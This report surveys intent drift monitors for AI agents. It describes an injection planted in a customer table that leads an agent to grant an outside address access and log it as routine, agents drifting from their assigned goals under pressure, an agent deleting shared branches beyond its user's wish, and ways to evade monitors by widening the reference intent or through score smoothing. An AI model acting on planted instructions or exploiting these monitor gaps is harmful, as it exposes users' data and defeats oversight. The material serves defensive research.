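# Intent drift detection in AI agents, and prompt injections that widen the intent being monitored

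## Agents, prompt injection and the intent that monitors refer to

Intent drift detection is a security technique in which a monitor compares an AI agent's actions with a statement of what its user or operator wants, and raises an alarm when they differ. Agents already read inboxes, move money, edit code and retrieve patient records, and outsiders can steer them by planting text in the material they read. Attackers can also target the statement of intent, since a monitor that works from a broader statement will allow more actions.

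### The agent loop and prompt injection

In this field, an agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool is a software function, such as one that searches a mailbox or sends a payment, and the program around the model runs it when the model's output calls for it. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a dataset of agent runs, describes the loop as a sequence of steps. The user gives an instruction. At each step the model writes some brief reasoning, picks a tool and fills in its arguments, and the tool returns an output, called an observation. The observation is added to the text the model works from, so the next action depends on it. The full record of the steps is called a trajectory.

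An agent's trusted input is the system prompt, in which the developer or operator sets the agent's role and rules, and the user's request. The rest of its input is untrusted and consists of web pages, emails, documents, tool outputs and stored notes that other people can write to. The model receives all of it as text, and *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model has no formal way to distinguish instructions from data.

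Prompt injection exploits this weakness. In a direct injection, the person typing to the model overrides the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the agent fetches while working, so the attacker never has to contact the agent. The *Technical Blog* of NIST, the US standards agency, uses "agent hijacking" for indirect injections that cause an agent to take unintended, harmful actions.

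### An example: the data-quality agent

*Permission isn't purpose*, a post by Sinha and Zaharia that the data company Databricks published in August 2026, describes an agent that automates data-quality checks. A user asks it to check a table of customers and post a summary to the team's dashboard. The agent has three tools: one reads a table, one posts to the dashboard, and one grants a user access to a table. The check doesn't require the third tool, but the agent uses it for other jobs, such as giving an analyst access to a dataset it has just checked. The agent's owner therefore cannot simply remove the tool.

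Customer tables are full of text that outsiders supply, such as support notes and form comments. Without touching the agent or its tools, the attacker fills one of these fields with an instruction disguised as a system message. The message cites an external audit as the reason to give an outside address read access to the table, and ends with an instruction to continue the check. In the demonstration, the agent granted the access, updated the dashboard, and logged the change as routine audit activity. The user got the summary they had asked for and had no obvious reason to look further.

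An ordinary access check would not have helped. It looks up whether an identity may perform an action on a resource, and the agent was using its own valid credentials throughout.

| Tool call | Does the agent's identity permit it? | Does the task call for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the customers table | Yes | Yes |
| Post the summary to the dashboard | Yes | Yes |
| Grant an outside address access to the table | Yes | No |

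The access check covers only the middle column. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, describes the same gap in conventional operating systems. Users authorise a task, but the system gives out general powers over files, networks and processes. A check against the task covers the right-hand column. In Databricks' own demonstration, its Omnigent software enforced such a check, which stopped the grant but still let the summary go out.

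Whether the grant falls within the intent depends on how the task is worded. If the task is "Run the quality check and post a summary", the grant is outside the intent. Adding "and complete any related audit steps" puts it inside, even though the agent, the tools and the attacker's note are unchanged. Sinha and Zaharia do not let a running agent set its own intent silently, because an injection could get the model to declare a broad one.

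### What a drift monitor does, and what counts as drift

A drift monitor compares an agent's actions with a reference intent, which is a statement, plan or profile of the agent's task. It checks the actions one at a time before they run or together afterwards, then allows, flags or blocks them, or passes the decision to a person. Microsoft's *MCP06*, part of a security guide for agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, describes a simple version. The operator keeps the user's original goal in trusted context and checks every planned tool call against it. If the agent's actions diverge from the goal over the session, the system pauses until a human re-authenticates. Under this scheme, a request to read something should never lead to a call that deletes or exports.

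*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) states the comparison formally. Let *a* be what the agent does at some step, *h* the context at that step, and *P* the reference. A function C(*a*, *h*, *P*) equals 1 if the action is consistent with the reference in that context and 0 if it is not. The run preserves intent if C equals 1 at every step; otherwise, it exhibits drift.

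An injected instruction is part of *h*, and it causes drift only if it changes some *a* so that C drops to 0. If the data-quality agent reads the planted note, treats it as one more customer comment and posts its summary, an attack has taken place but the agent has not drifted. Copty and colleagues call this an attempted induction of drift. They count plans and changes to memory as behaviour, as well as tool calls, so an agent that plans the grant has drifted even if something blocks the call.

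The definition also leaves the method vulnerable because it treats *P* as given. Copty and colleagues explicitly assume that the sources from which they derive the reference are authentic and uncompromised. If an attacker can replace *P* with something broader, C can equal 1 for the attacker's own action, in which case the monitor detects no drift.

Distinguishing injection attempts from drift is useful because many injections fail, and a monitor that halts the agent whenever suspicious text appears will often interrupt legitimate work. Pinjari and Saint-Germain made this distinction in their data by labelling every step as benign, as the point where a successful injection enters, as hijacked, or as a failed injection that the agent refused. A simple classifier they trained on surface features flagged the failed attacks at nearly twice the rate of benign runs. An operator may still want to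 log attempts to identify which sources of content to distrust, without stopping the agent for each one.

### Competing uses of "intent drift"

The term has no settled meaning, and papers that share it may be measuring different things.

- **Departure from the user's goal.** Microsoft's guide uses the term for actions that diverge from the anchored goal during a session. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, a paper on long dialogues, uses it for conversations that gradually diverge from what the user wanted although each step looks correct. No attacker need be involved.
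- **Departure from a deployment's purpose.** For Copty and colleagues the reference is an "Intent Profile" of the agent's role and limits, and the user's request is one of the things under test. A travel agent that obligingly writes code for its user has drifted in their sense while doing exactly what the user asked.
- **Departure from a declared manifest.** Zhao and colleagues require each agent to submit a structured list of the capabilities it needs. Drift is then a mismatch between this manifest and the agent's actual objective, as when a program declares data analysis and contains code for scanning networks.
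- **The user's own change of mind.** Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, apply the term to agents that go on following parts of a request which the user has since replaced or withdrawn.

In this report, intent drift means that an agent's actions depart from the reference intent, whatever the cause. The reference may describe a single task or a whole deployment, as long as it is clear which one a given monitor uses. A user's change of mind doesn't count as intent drift, because it changes what the reference should contain.

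### Three ways for actions and reference to part

Security work concentrates on prompt injection as the cause of intent drift, but agents can also drift without an attacker and set off the same alarm. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), published at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, placed agents in a simulated stock market as portfolio managers. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. News items and emails from stakeholders then pushed the agents towards a competing goal, such as profit. The fuller version (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025, *Technical Report*) specifies that these messages never directly instructed the agents to change the goal, which separates the experiment from a test of prompt injection.

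The researchers measured the share of its available budget that an agent invested in line with its goal, both in a baseline run without pressure and in a run under pressure. The drift score was the baseline share minus the share under pressure, so an agent that fell from 80% to 60% scored 0.2. They tested four models, with 20 random seeds per condition. With a plainly worded prompt, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift significantly in every case.

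In later, harder conditions, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily as a means to an end and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), though all four models drifted to some degree. The most likely mechanism is that the agent imitates what is already in its context. Filling the context with one repeated token produced little drift, whereas filling it with examples of the agent answering in nonsense produced much more. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

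Newer models hold up better under the same pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, reran the simulation and found practically no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. But when newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the settings. An agent that takes over another agent's unfinished work may therefore depart from its reference even when the record contains no hostile text.

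In the original study, drift through inaction, such as failing to sell stocks that no longer fitted the goal, tended to be larger than drift through action. This is a problem for monitors that check tool calls as they arrive, because they have nothing to check when an agent fails to make a call it should have made.

The remaining cause is the user. Suppose that, halfway through the quality check, the user asks the agent to give a colleague access to the table. The agent calls the grant tool, and the monitor reports drift because the reference still covers only a check and a summary. The agent has departed from the reference, but the alarm is false because the user asked for the change, and the remedy is to update the reference. However, the injected note led to the same kind of tool call, and the two calls differ in who asked for them. A monitor that updates its reference from the running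 session must therefore identify the source of the request correctly every time.

### AgentDojo and the measures

Much of the evidence on injection defences comes from AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising the day's appointments, and a smaller set of injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. The injected text appears in an email or a file, where an outsider could plausibly have put it. Pairing user tasks with injection tasks within each setting gives 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations, so scores from different years may not be based on the same cases.

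After the run, ordinary code determines the outcome by checking the simulated accounts, for example to see whether the money moved or the email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the evaluator because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the evaluator. The same concern applies to any monitor that relies on a language model.

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, such as making a payment. A defence can bring this rate to zero by blocking everything, so AgentDojo also reports how many user tasks the agent completes with and without an attack.

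How often a model follows an injection depends as much on the test set-up as on the model. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo, placing identical injected text in either a tool's output or its description. Gemini 3 Flash followed the injection in 8.8% of cases when it was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 followed it in 54.9% of cases when it was in the output and 6.8% when it was in the description.

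The rate also doesn't count every departure from the task. On WASP, a benchmark for web agents that Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite, injections diverted agents in up to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's full goal in at most 16%. By the definition of drift above, a diverted agent has drifted even if the attack fails to achieve that goal.

Monitors need their own measures, such as the false alarm rate, which is the percentage of runs that trigger an alert among those in which the agent did nothing wrong. The rate depends on which runs the tester puts in this category. Pinjari and Saint-Germain include runs in which the agent resisted an injection and harmless runs whose content resembles an attack, and they recommend reporting each group separately.

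AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector's suspicion scores separate attacks from harmless runs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless run, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Copty and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.949 for their own detector on more than 10,000 AgentDojo runs, which means it scores the attack higher about 19 times in 20.

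A monitor with a high AUROC can still be unusable, because attacks are rare in most deployments. Suppose an agent has 10,000 harmless runs and 10 hijacked ones. A monitor that catches 9 of the hijacked runs and flags 2% of the harmless ones will raise 200 false alarms and 9 real ones. Whoever reviews the alerts will be under pressure to approve the flagged runs quickly, or to loosen the reference intent until the alerts stop.

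## Where the monitor's reference comes from

How easily someone can widen a reference intent depends on where it comes from. Current designs draw on six sources: the user's first message, all of the user's messages, a declaration by the agent, a plan made before the agent reads outside data, a profile of the deployed agent, and a record of past behaviour.

| Reference | Who writes it | What text can shape it | When it becomes fixed | Later changes |
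|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message | The user | The request, including anything the user pastes into it | Before the agent starts | None |
| All user messages | The user, turn by turn | Any message that arrives under the user's label | Not until the session ends | Grows with each message |
| Declared intent | The agent or its developer | The agent's code and prompt, and whatever it has read by then | When the system accepts the declaration | Only through a new declaration |
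| Advance plan | A model working from the request | The request | Before the agent reads outside data | None in strict designs, but some revise the plan |
| Deployment profile | The organisation and the developer | Policies, role descriptions and the agent's configuration | At deployment | When a policy or the configuration changes |
| Learned baseline | Software that records earlier runs or corrections | Whatever happened in those runs | After a learning period | Continuous in some designs |

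### The user's messages

If the reference is the first message alone, nothing the agent reads later can broaden it. Several research monitors work this way. AlignmentCheck, an open-source monitor, uses a language model to audit the agent's actions. According to Copty and colleagues, it treats the user's original request as the authorised objective. Google has built a similar check into Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that vetoes any proposed action that doesn't serve the user's stated goal. The critic receives metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot give it instructions directly.

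But people add to their requests as they go, and a monitor that ignores later messages will report drift each time. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, therefore uses all the user's messages. In its auto mode, a language model classifier approves or blocks risky actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes tool results because injected text arrives in them. It also removes the agent's own prose, because the agent might argue that the user had implicitly approved an action. Without the tool results, however, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job's identifier in a query result or invented it.

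Anthropic's engineers also tried giving the classifier only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had clearly asked for. In this system, a reference therefore mainly reduces false alarms, since many dangerous actions look dangerous without one.

A message labelled as the user's may not come from a person. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives the first agent's instruction as its user message, so the task appears fully authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the work, while the real user's messages are still available for comparison.

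Even genuine messages can be too vague to show what the user authorised. One user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning lines of development in a code repository, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. Auto mode let 17% of them through, though 52 cases are too few for a precise rate. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but had accepted something the user said as consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't mention overwriting the repository's history. The engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

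### Declarations, plans and baselines

An agent can supply its own reference by declaring what it intends to do. In the AgenticOS operating system, this declaration is called the manifest. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that no analysis of a program's code can always establish whether it will keep to its manifest, because predicting the behaviour of arbitrary code is undecidable, so they restrict what the program can do. High-risk agents must use a limited programming language that contains only the operations in the manifest. For agents in ordinary languages, the system rejects every call it doesn't recognise, and actions with outside effects need approval from a person or a policy. These measures hold a program to its manifest, but they don't test whether the manifest itself is too broad.

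Another approach is to derive the reference from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, extracts the order of operations and the permitted flow of data from the trusted request, then limits how untrusted data can influence the run. Because the plan already exists when the agent reads an email, text in the email cannot shape it. This makes the agent less flexible, since agents often learn what they need to do next from the material they read. For this reason, DRIFT, a defence that compiles security rules from the request, revises those rules during the run.

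Chrome has a compromise of this kind. Besides the critic, Parker describes two lists of websites for each task, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. The agent can propose a new site, but a separate gating function that receives no untrusted web content has to approve it. The reference can therefore grow during the task without outside text directly influencing the decision. Google began with a simpler version that keeps only the list of sites where the agent may read and act.

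A learned baseline needs no written statement of intent. AgentGuardian, one of the few research systems of this type, learns normal behaviour during a trial phase and flags departures from it. Such a monitor can wrongly flag an unusual request from the user, and it can miss bad behaviour that was already present during the trial phase.

Software can also learn intents from users' past corrections. *LiveAsset* (2026) describes a system that stores these intents, selects those that match the situation of a new task, and keeps the selected set fixed until the task ends. Its checker runs after the agent's tool calls have taken effect but before the user receives the reply, and returns any unmet requirements to the agent for revision. The agent can then correct a bad summary, but the check runs too late to stop a payment.

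### The "intent anchoring" survey

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, call several of these designs "intent anchoring". An intent-anchoring design treats the user's ordinary task description, query history or earlier behaviour as the security standard and audits the agent against it, without asking the user to make any security decisions. They examined 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins, as of April 2026. Five of the papers described intent anchoring, but none of the production systems or plugins used it.

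| Paper | Source of the anchor |
|---|---|
| Task Shield | User's prompt |
| MELON | User's prompt |
| Agent-Sentry | User's prompt |
| DRIFT | User's query plus rules derived from it |
| AgentGuardian | Behavioural history |

The count of zero leaves out written rules, which a monitor can also compare actions with. People could write rules for the agent in 14 of the 21 systems, but Wang and colleagues count these rules under a separate category, policy specification, in which DRIFT and AgentGuardian appear a second time. The survey relied on public documentation for the production systems, so it could have missed undisclosed checks. It also doesn't name Chrome among its systems, although Google announced Chrome's critic in December 2025, before the survey's cut-off.

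Several companies now offer comparisons with the user's intent:

- **Anthropic** made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. In an October update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company extended that default to most Claude apps on the same plans. Auto mode is a hybrid, because the classifier applies a list of block rules and exceptions before it considers what the user authorised. It is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside, even when the user asks for them.
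- **Microsoft** offers a preview service that compares planned tool calls with the user's request. In an example from Microsoft's *Task adherence*, a customer asks how much data they have used this month and the agent prepares to change their subscription, which the service flags. Its input includes messages from the agent and its tools, which Anthropic withholds from its classifier.
- **OpenAI** checks whether agents built on its programming interface interpret the user's instructions properly when they handle sensitive data or make destructive changes. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, this monitor reviews the model's reasoning as well as its actions. It runs asynchronously, so an action may already be complete when the monitor stops the conversation.

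The security company Lakera has a detector in beta for dangerous actions outside an agent's "trusted mandate" (*Agent Behavior Defense*). The survey's figure of zero fairly reflected practice in the systems it covered, but it no longer describes the market.

Wang and colleagues had taken the zero as a sign that companies find human decisions more reliable. They suggest two further reasons, neither of which they tested: users don't notice an invisible safeguard, and a refusal with no visible cause is hard to explain to them. Their more lasting objection is that the reference itself, the user's request, can be too broad or too vague. If a user tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions, the request authorises whatever the file contains, including an attacker's text. If a user writes only "fix this bug", the request doesn't specify which files or systems the agent may touch. A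 more capable judge could not solve this, because the message doesn't contain the missing information.

Anthropic's data weaken the argument for relying on human approval instead. The company reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. However, Anthropic was studying its own product. The commands were also obviously dangerous, so the study measured attention more than knowledge of what a user wanted. Although people click through prompts, only the user can say what a vague request was meant to cover.

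### Microsoft's Intent Profile

An organisation can depend less on vague requests by writing down what the agent is for. Copty and colleagues at Microsoft build their reference from three sources. Organisational intent (*O*) covers company policy, compliance duties and acceptable-use rules. Role intent (*R*) covers the responsibilities, workflows and limits of the agent's job. Developer intent (*D*) covers the agent's system prompt, tools, knowledge sources and expected workflows.

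When the sources conflict, organisational intent takes precedence over role intent, and role intent over developer intent (*O* ≻ *R* ≻ *D*). A lower source may fill a gap that a higher one leaves, but it cannot authorise what a higher one prohibits. For example, the developer of the data-quality agent gave it a tool for granting access to tables. If company policy bans outside access to customer data, the agent still may not use the tool to share that data with an outside address.

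The user's request is not one of the sources, since users can be mistaken or hostile. An extraction step, carried out by a language model in Microsoft's experiments, turns the three sources into a profile *P* with five parts:

- **Purpose:** the agent's mission, expected outcomes and criteria for success.
- **Function:** the workflows and types of task that it may carry out.
- **Tools:** the tools it may use, and the conditions and limits on their use.
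- **Data:** the sources it may draw on, and restrictions on sensitive material.
- **Boundaries:** prohibited behaviour, and situations in which it must refuse, redirect or escalate.

The function C introduced earlier compares each behaviour *a*ₜ, in its context *h*ₜ, with this profile. For a run τ of *T* steps, the earlier definitions of preserved intent and drift become:

Preserve(τ, *P*) ⇔ C(*a*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *P*) = 1 for every *t* from 1 to *T*

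Drift(τ, *P*) ⇔ C(*a*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *P*) = 0 for at least one *t* from 1 to *T*

Nobody can compute C perfectly, so the detectors that Copty and colleagues tested are approximations of it.

They first tested whether a profile helps a language model classify requests. They generated a benchmark of 887 samples for 35 agents, each with one of four labels. A malicious sample has an explicit attack objective. An abusive sample has no such objective but deliberately tries to repurpose the agent. An out-of-scope sample asks in good faith for something outside the agent's job, and a benign sample fits the profile. They chose each label before a model wrote the text, and a manual review of 100 samples found 98 correctly labelled.

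The measure was macro-F1, which combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found) for each of the four labels, then averages the results. A classifier that received only the interaction scored 43%. Adding the raw policies and configuration raised this to 45%, and replacing them with the extracted profile raised it to 79%. The largest gain was on out-of-scope requests, where the score rose from 8% with the raw documents to 76% with the profile. Without a profile, the classifier had labeled most of these requests benign.

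The profile was extracted from the raw documents, so its advantage came from how it organised their content. The gain may be inflated because the same model, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, screened the benchmark samples and extracted the profiles. The samples and profiles may therefore reflect the same interpretation of where an agent's limits lie.

### What the AgentDojo results show

For the second test, GPT-4o agents produced 10,536 usable AgentDojo runs, 10,439 with an injection and 97 without. The attacker achieved their goal in 2,480 runs, which Copty and colleagues counted as drift. They counted all other runs, including failed attacks, as negatives. Four monitors, all built on GPT-4o, then scored the completed runs.

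| Monitor | What it adds to the record of the run | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | Nothing about the agent | 0.843 | 65.3% | 70.1% |
| Agent configuration | Raw system prompt and details of the agent | 0.897 | 68.4% | 91.4% |
| Intent Profile | Extracted profile | 0.949 | 75.9% | 93.3% |
| AlignmentCheck | User's request as the authorised objective | 0.909 | 95.9% | 91.2% |

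The first three monitors give the clearest evidence that the reference matters, because they differ mainly in the information they have about the agent. The monitor with no such information ranks a negative run above a successful attack about one time in six, compared with one time in twenty for the monitor with the profile.

Some of that gain may come from rules included in the profile for this experiment, rather than from the agent's purpose. The rules cover how far to trust tool outputs and where the arguments of a tool call may come from. They are direct advice on spotting injections, and the experiment did not test the profile without them.

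The comparison with AlignmentCheck is less clear. The table gives precision and recall at a fixed suspicion-score cut-off of 0.5. At that cut-off, the published rates imply about 730 false alarms for the profile monitor and about 100 for AlignmentCheck, while the profile monitor catches only about 50 more of the 2,480 successful attacks. Copty and colleagues prefer AUROC because the monitors' scores are not on a common scale, and a different cut-off could reduce the profile monitor's false alarms. AlignmentCheck has the lower AUROC, 0.909, because the 9% of attacks it missed must have scored below most negative runs. An operator choosing between the two would have to set the cut-off using runs from their own deployment. AgentDojo is of little use for this because nearly all its negatives are failed attacks and only 97 are ordinary work.

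These figures indicate how much a sound reference helps a judge, but not how far a corrupted one would mislead it. In the paper's threat model, the attacker can send any request and can control emails, documents, web pages and tool outputs, but cannot alter the policies, the configuration, the extraction step or the monitor. The profile was therefore intact in every run. A judge that improves this much with a good profile is evidently using it, which is a reason to expect that a broadened profile would also change its decisions.

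### Specific requests and stable profiles

A profile changes only when the organisation changes a policy or reconfigures the agent, so an injection in an email cannot directly change it. But a profile has to permit everything the role may require. The profile of AgentDojo's banking agent must allow payments, and the attacker also wants a payment. Only the user's request to pay a particular bill distinguishes the right payment from the wrong one. The profile monitor in Copty and colleagues' test received the user's request along with the run, so its score does not measure how a profile would perform alone.

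Their third experiment tested methods that rewrite or block content before the agent receives it, and measured how often a simulated agent refused unwanted requests and completed legitimate ones. It compared the profile-based method with DataFilter, which strips injected instructions from external data.

| Type of request | No protection | DataFilter | Profile-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 97% | 90% | 91% |
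| Out of scope | 49% | 67% | 85% |
| Abusive | 85% | 90% | 96% |
| Malicious | 44% | 66% | 66% |

The profile did much better than DataFilter on out-of-scope requests but no better on malicious ones. It describes the agent's job, which helps with requests outside it. Catching an attack that stays within the job takes a narrower reference.

The data-quality agent shows how a profile and the user's request can work together. A profile that includes the company's ban on outside access rules out a grant to the attacker's address but permits one to an analyst inside the company, since that is part of the agent's work. The request for a check and a summary rules out both grants. If the user later asks the agent to do "whatever the audit needs", the request no longer clearly rules out either grant, but the profile still rules out the outside one. An operator can require every action to fit both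 references, but this will block legitimate work whenever either is out of date.

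## Comparing actions with the reference by rules, similarity scores and language-model judges

Once a monitor has a reference, it must determine whether the function C equals 1 or 0 for each action. Some monitors turn the reference into rules and check them with ordinary code. Others measure how similar the action is in meaning to the reference, or ask a language model, called a judge, whether the action serves the task.

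| Method | What goes in | What the monitor computes | What comes out | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | A structured plan and a tool call | Whether the tool, its arguments and its place in the order fit the plan | Allow, flag or block | Blocks useful steps that the plan left out |
| Similarity score | The text of the reference and of the action | A distance between two lists of numbers | A score to compare with a threshold | Passes a harmful action worded like the task |
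| Judge | The reference, the action and some of the history | A language model's assessment | A verdict or score, sometimes with a reason | Accepts a plausible link between an action and a broad request |

### Rules: the intent graph

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) turns the user's request into a graph of goals. A language model writes the graph once per task, before the agent reads any tool output. The model receives the agent's system message, the user's request and the catalogue of available tools. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the graph in a median of 5.7 microseconds.

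The graph is a tuple *G* = (*V*, *E*, Λ, Π, *R*):

- ***V*** is the set of goals.
- ***E*** is the set of preconditions. An edge *u* → *v* means that goal *v* cannot start until goal *u* is satisfied.
- **Λ** gives the tools that the agent may use for each goal.
- **Π** gives each goal a scope predicate, which is a true-or-false test on the arguments of a call.
- ***R*** marks whether the agent may repeat a goal.

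The model that writes the graph follows three instructions. It lists only the tools the request plausibly needs. It restricts an argument only when the request itself determines the value, so it restricts a recipient whom the user names but not an address that the agent must look up. It adds a precondition only if one goal needs the result of another or the user stated the order.

These definitions could turn the data-quality task from the Databricks example into a graph with two goals. The goal "check the table" authorises the reading tool, and its scope predicate limits reading to the customers table. The goal "post the summary" authorises the dashboard tool, limits its scope to the team's dashboard, and has the check as its precondition. Shavit did not test this task, but the algorithm would treat the agent's calls as follows.

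| Tool call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Post a summary before reading the table | Block | The check is not yet satisfied |
| Read the customers table | Allow | Tool, scope and order all fit |
| Read the payroll table | Flag | The scope predicate is false |
| Post to the team's dashboard after the check | Allow | Tool, scope and order all fit |
| Grant an outside address access to the table | Block | No goal authorises the tool |

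The next check simulates which later goals a call would unlock and blocks the call if they include highly privileged administrative steps, though it never caught a malicious call in Shavit's tests. Another check stores the arguments of failed calls and flags any call in the next 30 seconds that reuses them. If the agent tried and failed to give the attacker's address access, then put that address in its summary, this check would flag the summary.

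The note planted in the customer table cannot change the graph because, like other plans made in advance, the graph is built before the agent reads the note. But if the request also says "and complete any related audit steps", the model may classify the grant tool as plausibly necessary and add a third goal to the graph. The request names no recipient, so the scope predicate would leave the address open, and the attacker's grant would pass the tool, scope and order checks.

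Shavit's threat model excludes this case. It assumes that the attacker controls what the tools return, and that the request, the tool catalogue, the graph and the checking code can be trusted. One experiment still tests what happens when the wrong person supplies the request. Shavit combined AgentDojo tasks into long sessions for 12 simulated users. In some sessions an injection hijacked one or two tasks, and in others a different user took over partway through. With the false alarm rate set at 5% of calls, the audit caught 76.2% of the injected calls but only 5.3% of the calls made after a takeover, which is no better than chance, because the new user's requests had produced new graphs and the agent's actions matched them.

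### What the intent graph stops and what it costs

Shavit tested the audit by replaying AgentDojo logs from a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Without a defence, 45.7% of the attacks on the 76 held-out tasks succeeded. The full audit reduced this to 3.3%, but it flagged at least one call in 40.4% of harmless tasks.

Testing versions with fewer checks shows which checks provide the protection. In the attack success rates below, an attack counts as stopped if the audit flags the first malicious call that does more than read the user's own data.

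| Version of the audit | Attack success | Harmless tasks with a flag | Harmless tasks with a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| List of tools only | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments, local reads exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |

Most of the protection comes from the plan's list of tools. An average plan names about four tools from a catalogue of 11 to 28, which rules out most of what an attacker might want. The short list also causes many of the false alarms, since at least 15% of the harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. Argument checks are often weak, because 61% of goals leave the arguments open. Order checks add the least protection for the false alarms they cause. Compared with checking only tools and arguments, they lowered attack success by 2.2 percentage points and flagged another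 7.5% of harmless tasks.

Exempting "local reads", such as searching the user's own mail or calendar, removed many false alarms without letting more attacks reach their harmful step. Web page fetches still needed checking, because the agent can send data out in the address it requests. When Shavit exempted them as well, attack success under the full audit rose from 2.0% to 5.8%. Exempting local reads also creates a risk that the benchmark barely measures. In the data-quality task, the agent could read the payroll table without any check, so the monitor would have to catch any later attempt to send the data out.

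A much simpler defence, AgentDojo's own tool filter, performed almost as well. It has a language model choose the relevant tools before the agent starts. In the published runs, the filter held attack success to 6.5%, and the agent completed 69.7% of tasks when no attack was present, compared with 67.1% without the filter. Shavit does not claim to beat it. The filter was tested live, whereas the audit's figures come from a replay, which assumes that a blocked agent finds no other route to the attacker's goal and that a harmless task fails once the audit blocks a call.

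The measured benefit of the audit also depends on the age of the agent. In Shavit's live test with GPT-5.2, the model followed the injection in none of 20 runs, so the audit had no successful injections to prevent. The large reductions therefore show how well the audit protects agents that are about as easy to hijack as GPT-4o was in 2024.

### Similarity scores

A similarity monitor starts by converting text into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to compare the embedding of the reference, **r**, with that of an action, **a**, is cosine distance:

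*d*(**r**, **a**) = 1 − (**r** · **a**) / (‖**r**‖ ‖**a**‖)

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The monitor raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold.

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this kind to keep customer-service agents from drifting when they retry a failed task. The reference, called the "active intent", combines the original goal with guidance that a language model wrote after examining the failed run. AgentTether embeds this text and the agent's current action, and scores how dissimilar they are. The threshold depends on the risk: 0.35 for destructive actions, 0.55 for gathering information and 0.50 for everything else. A language model must confirm high-risk cases before the system intervenes.

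AgentTether also smooths the scores it computes after tool calls, so that one exploratory step does not set off an intervention. It uses an exponential moving average over five steps with α = 0.3. In the standard form of that average, the smoothed score at step *t* is

*m*ₜ = α*d*ₜ + (1 − α)*m*ₜ₋₁

This invented example shows how the parts interact. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but each one here has three. Let the data-quality request be (2, 2, 1), the call that reads the customers table (2, 1, 2), and the call that grants access to the outside address (2, −1, 2). Each has a Euclidean length of 3, so the denominator is always 9.

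- Distance of the read: 1 − (4 + 2 + 2)/9 ≈ 0.11
- Distance of the grant: 1 − (4 − 2 + 2)/9 ≈ 0.56
- Smoothed score after the grant: 0.3 × 0.56 + 0.7 × 0.11 ≈ 0.24

The grant's own score exceeds all three thresholds, but smoothing brings it below even the strictest one. Averaging suits an agent that drifts gradually, but an attacker may need only a single call. AgentTether also checks a tool call after the tool has executed, so the outside address would already have access.

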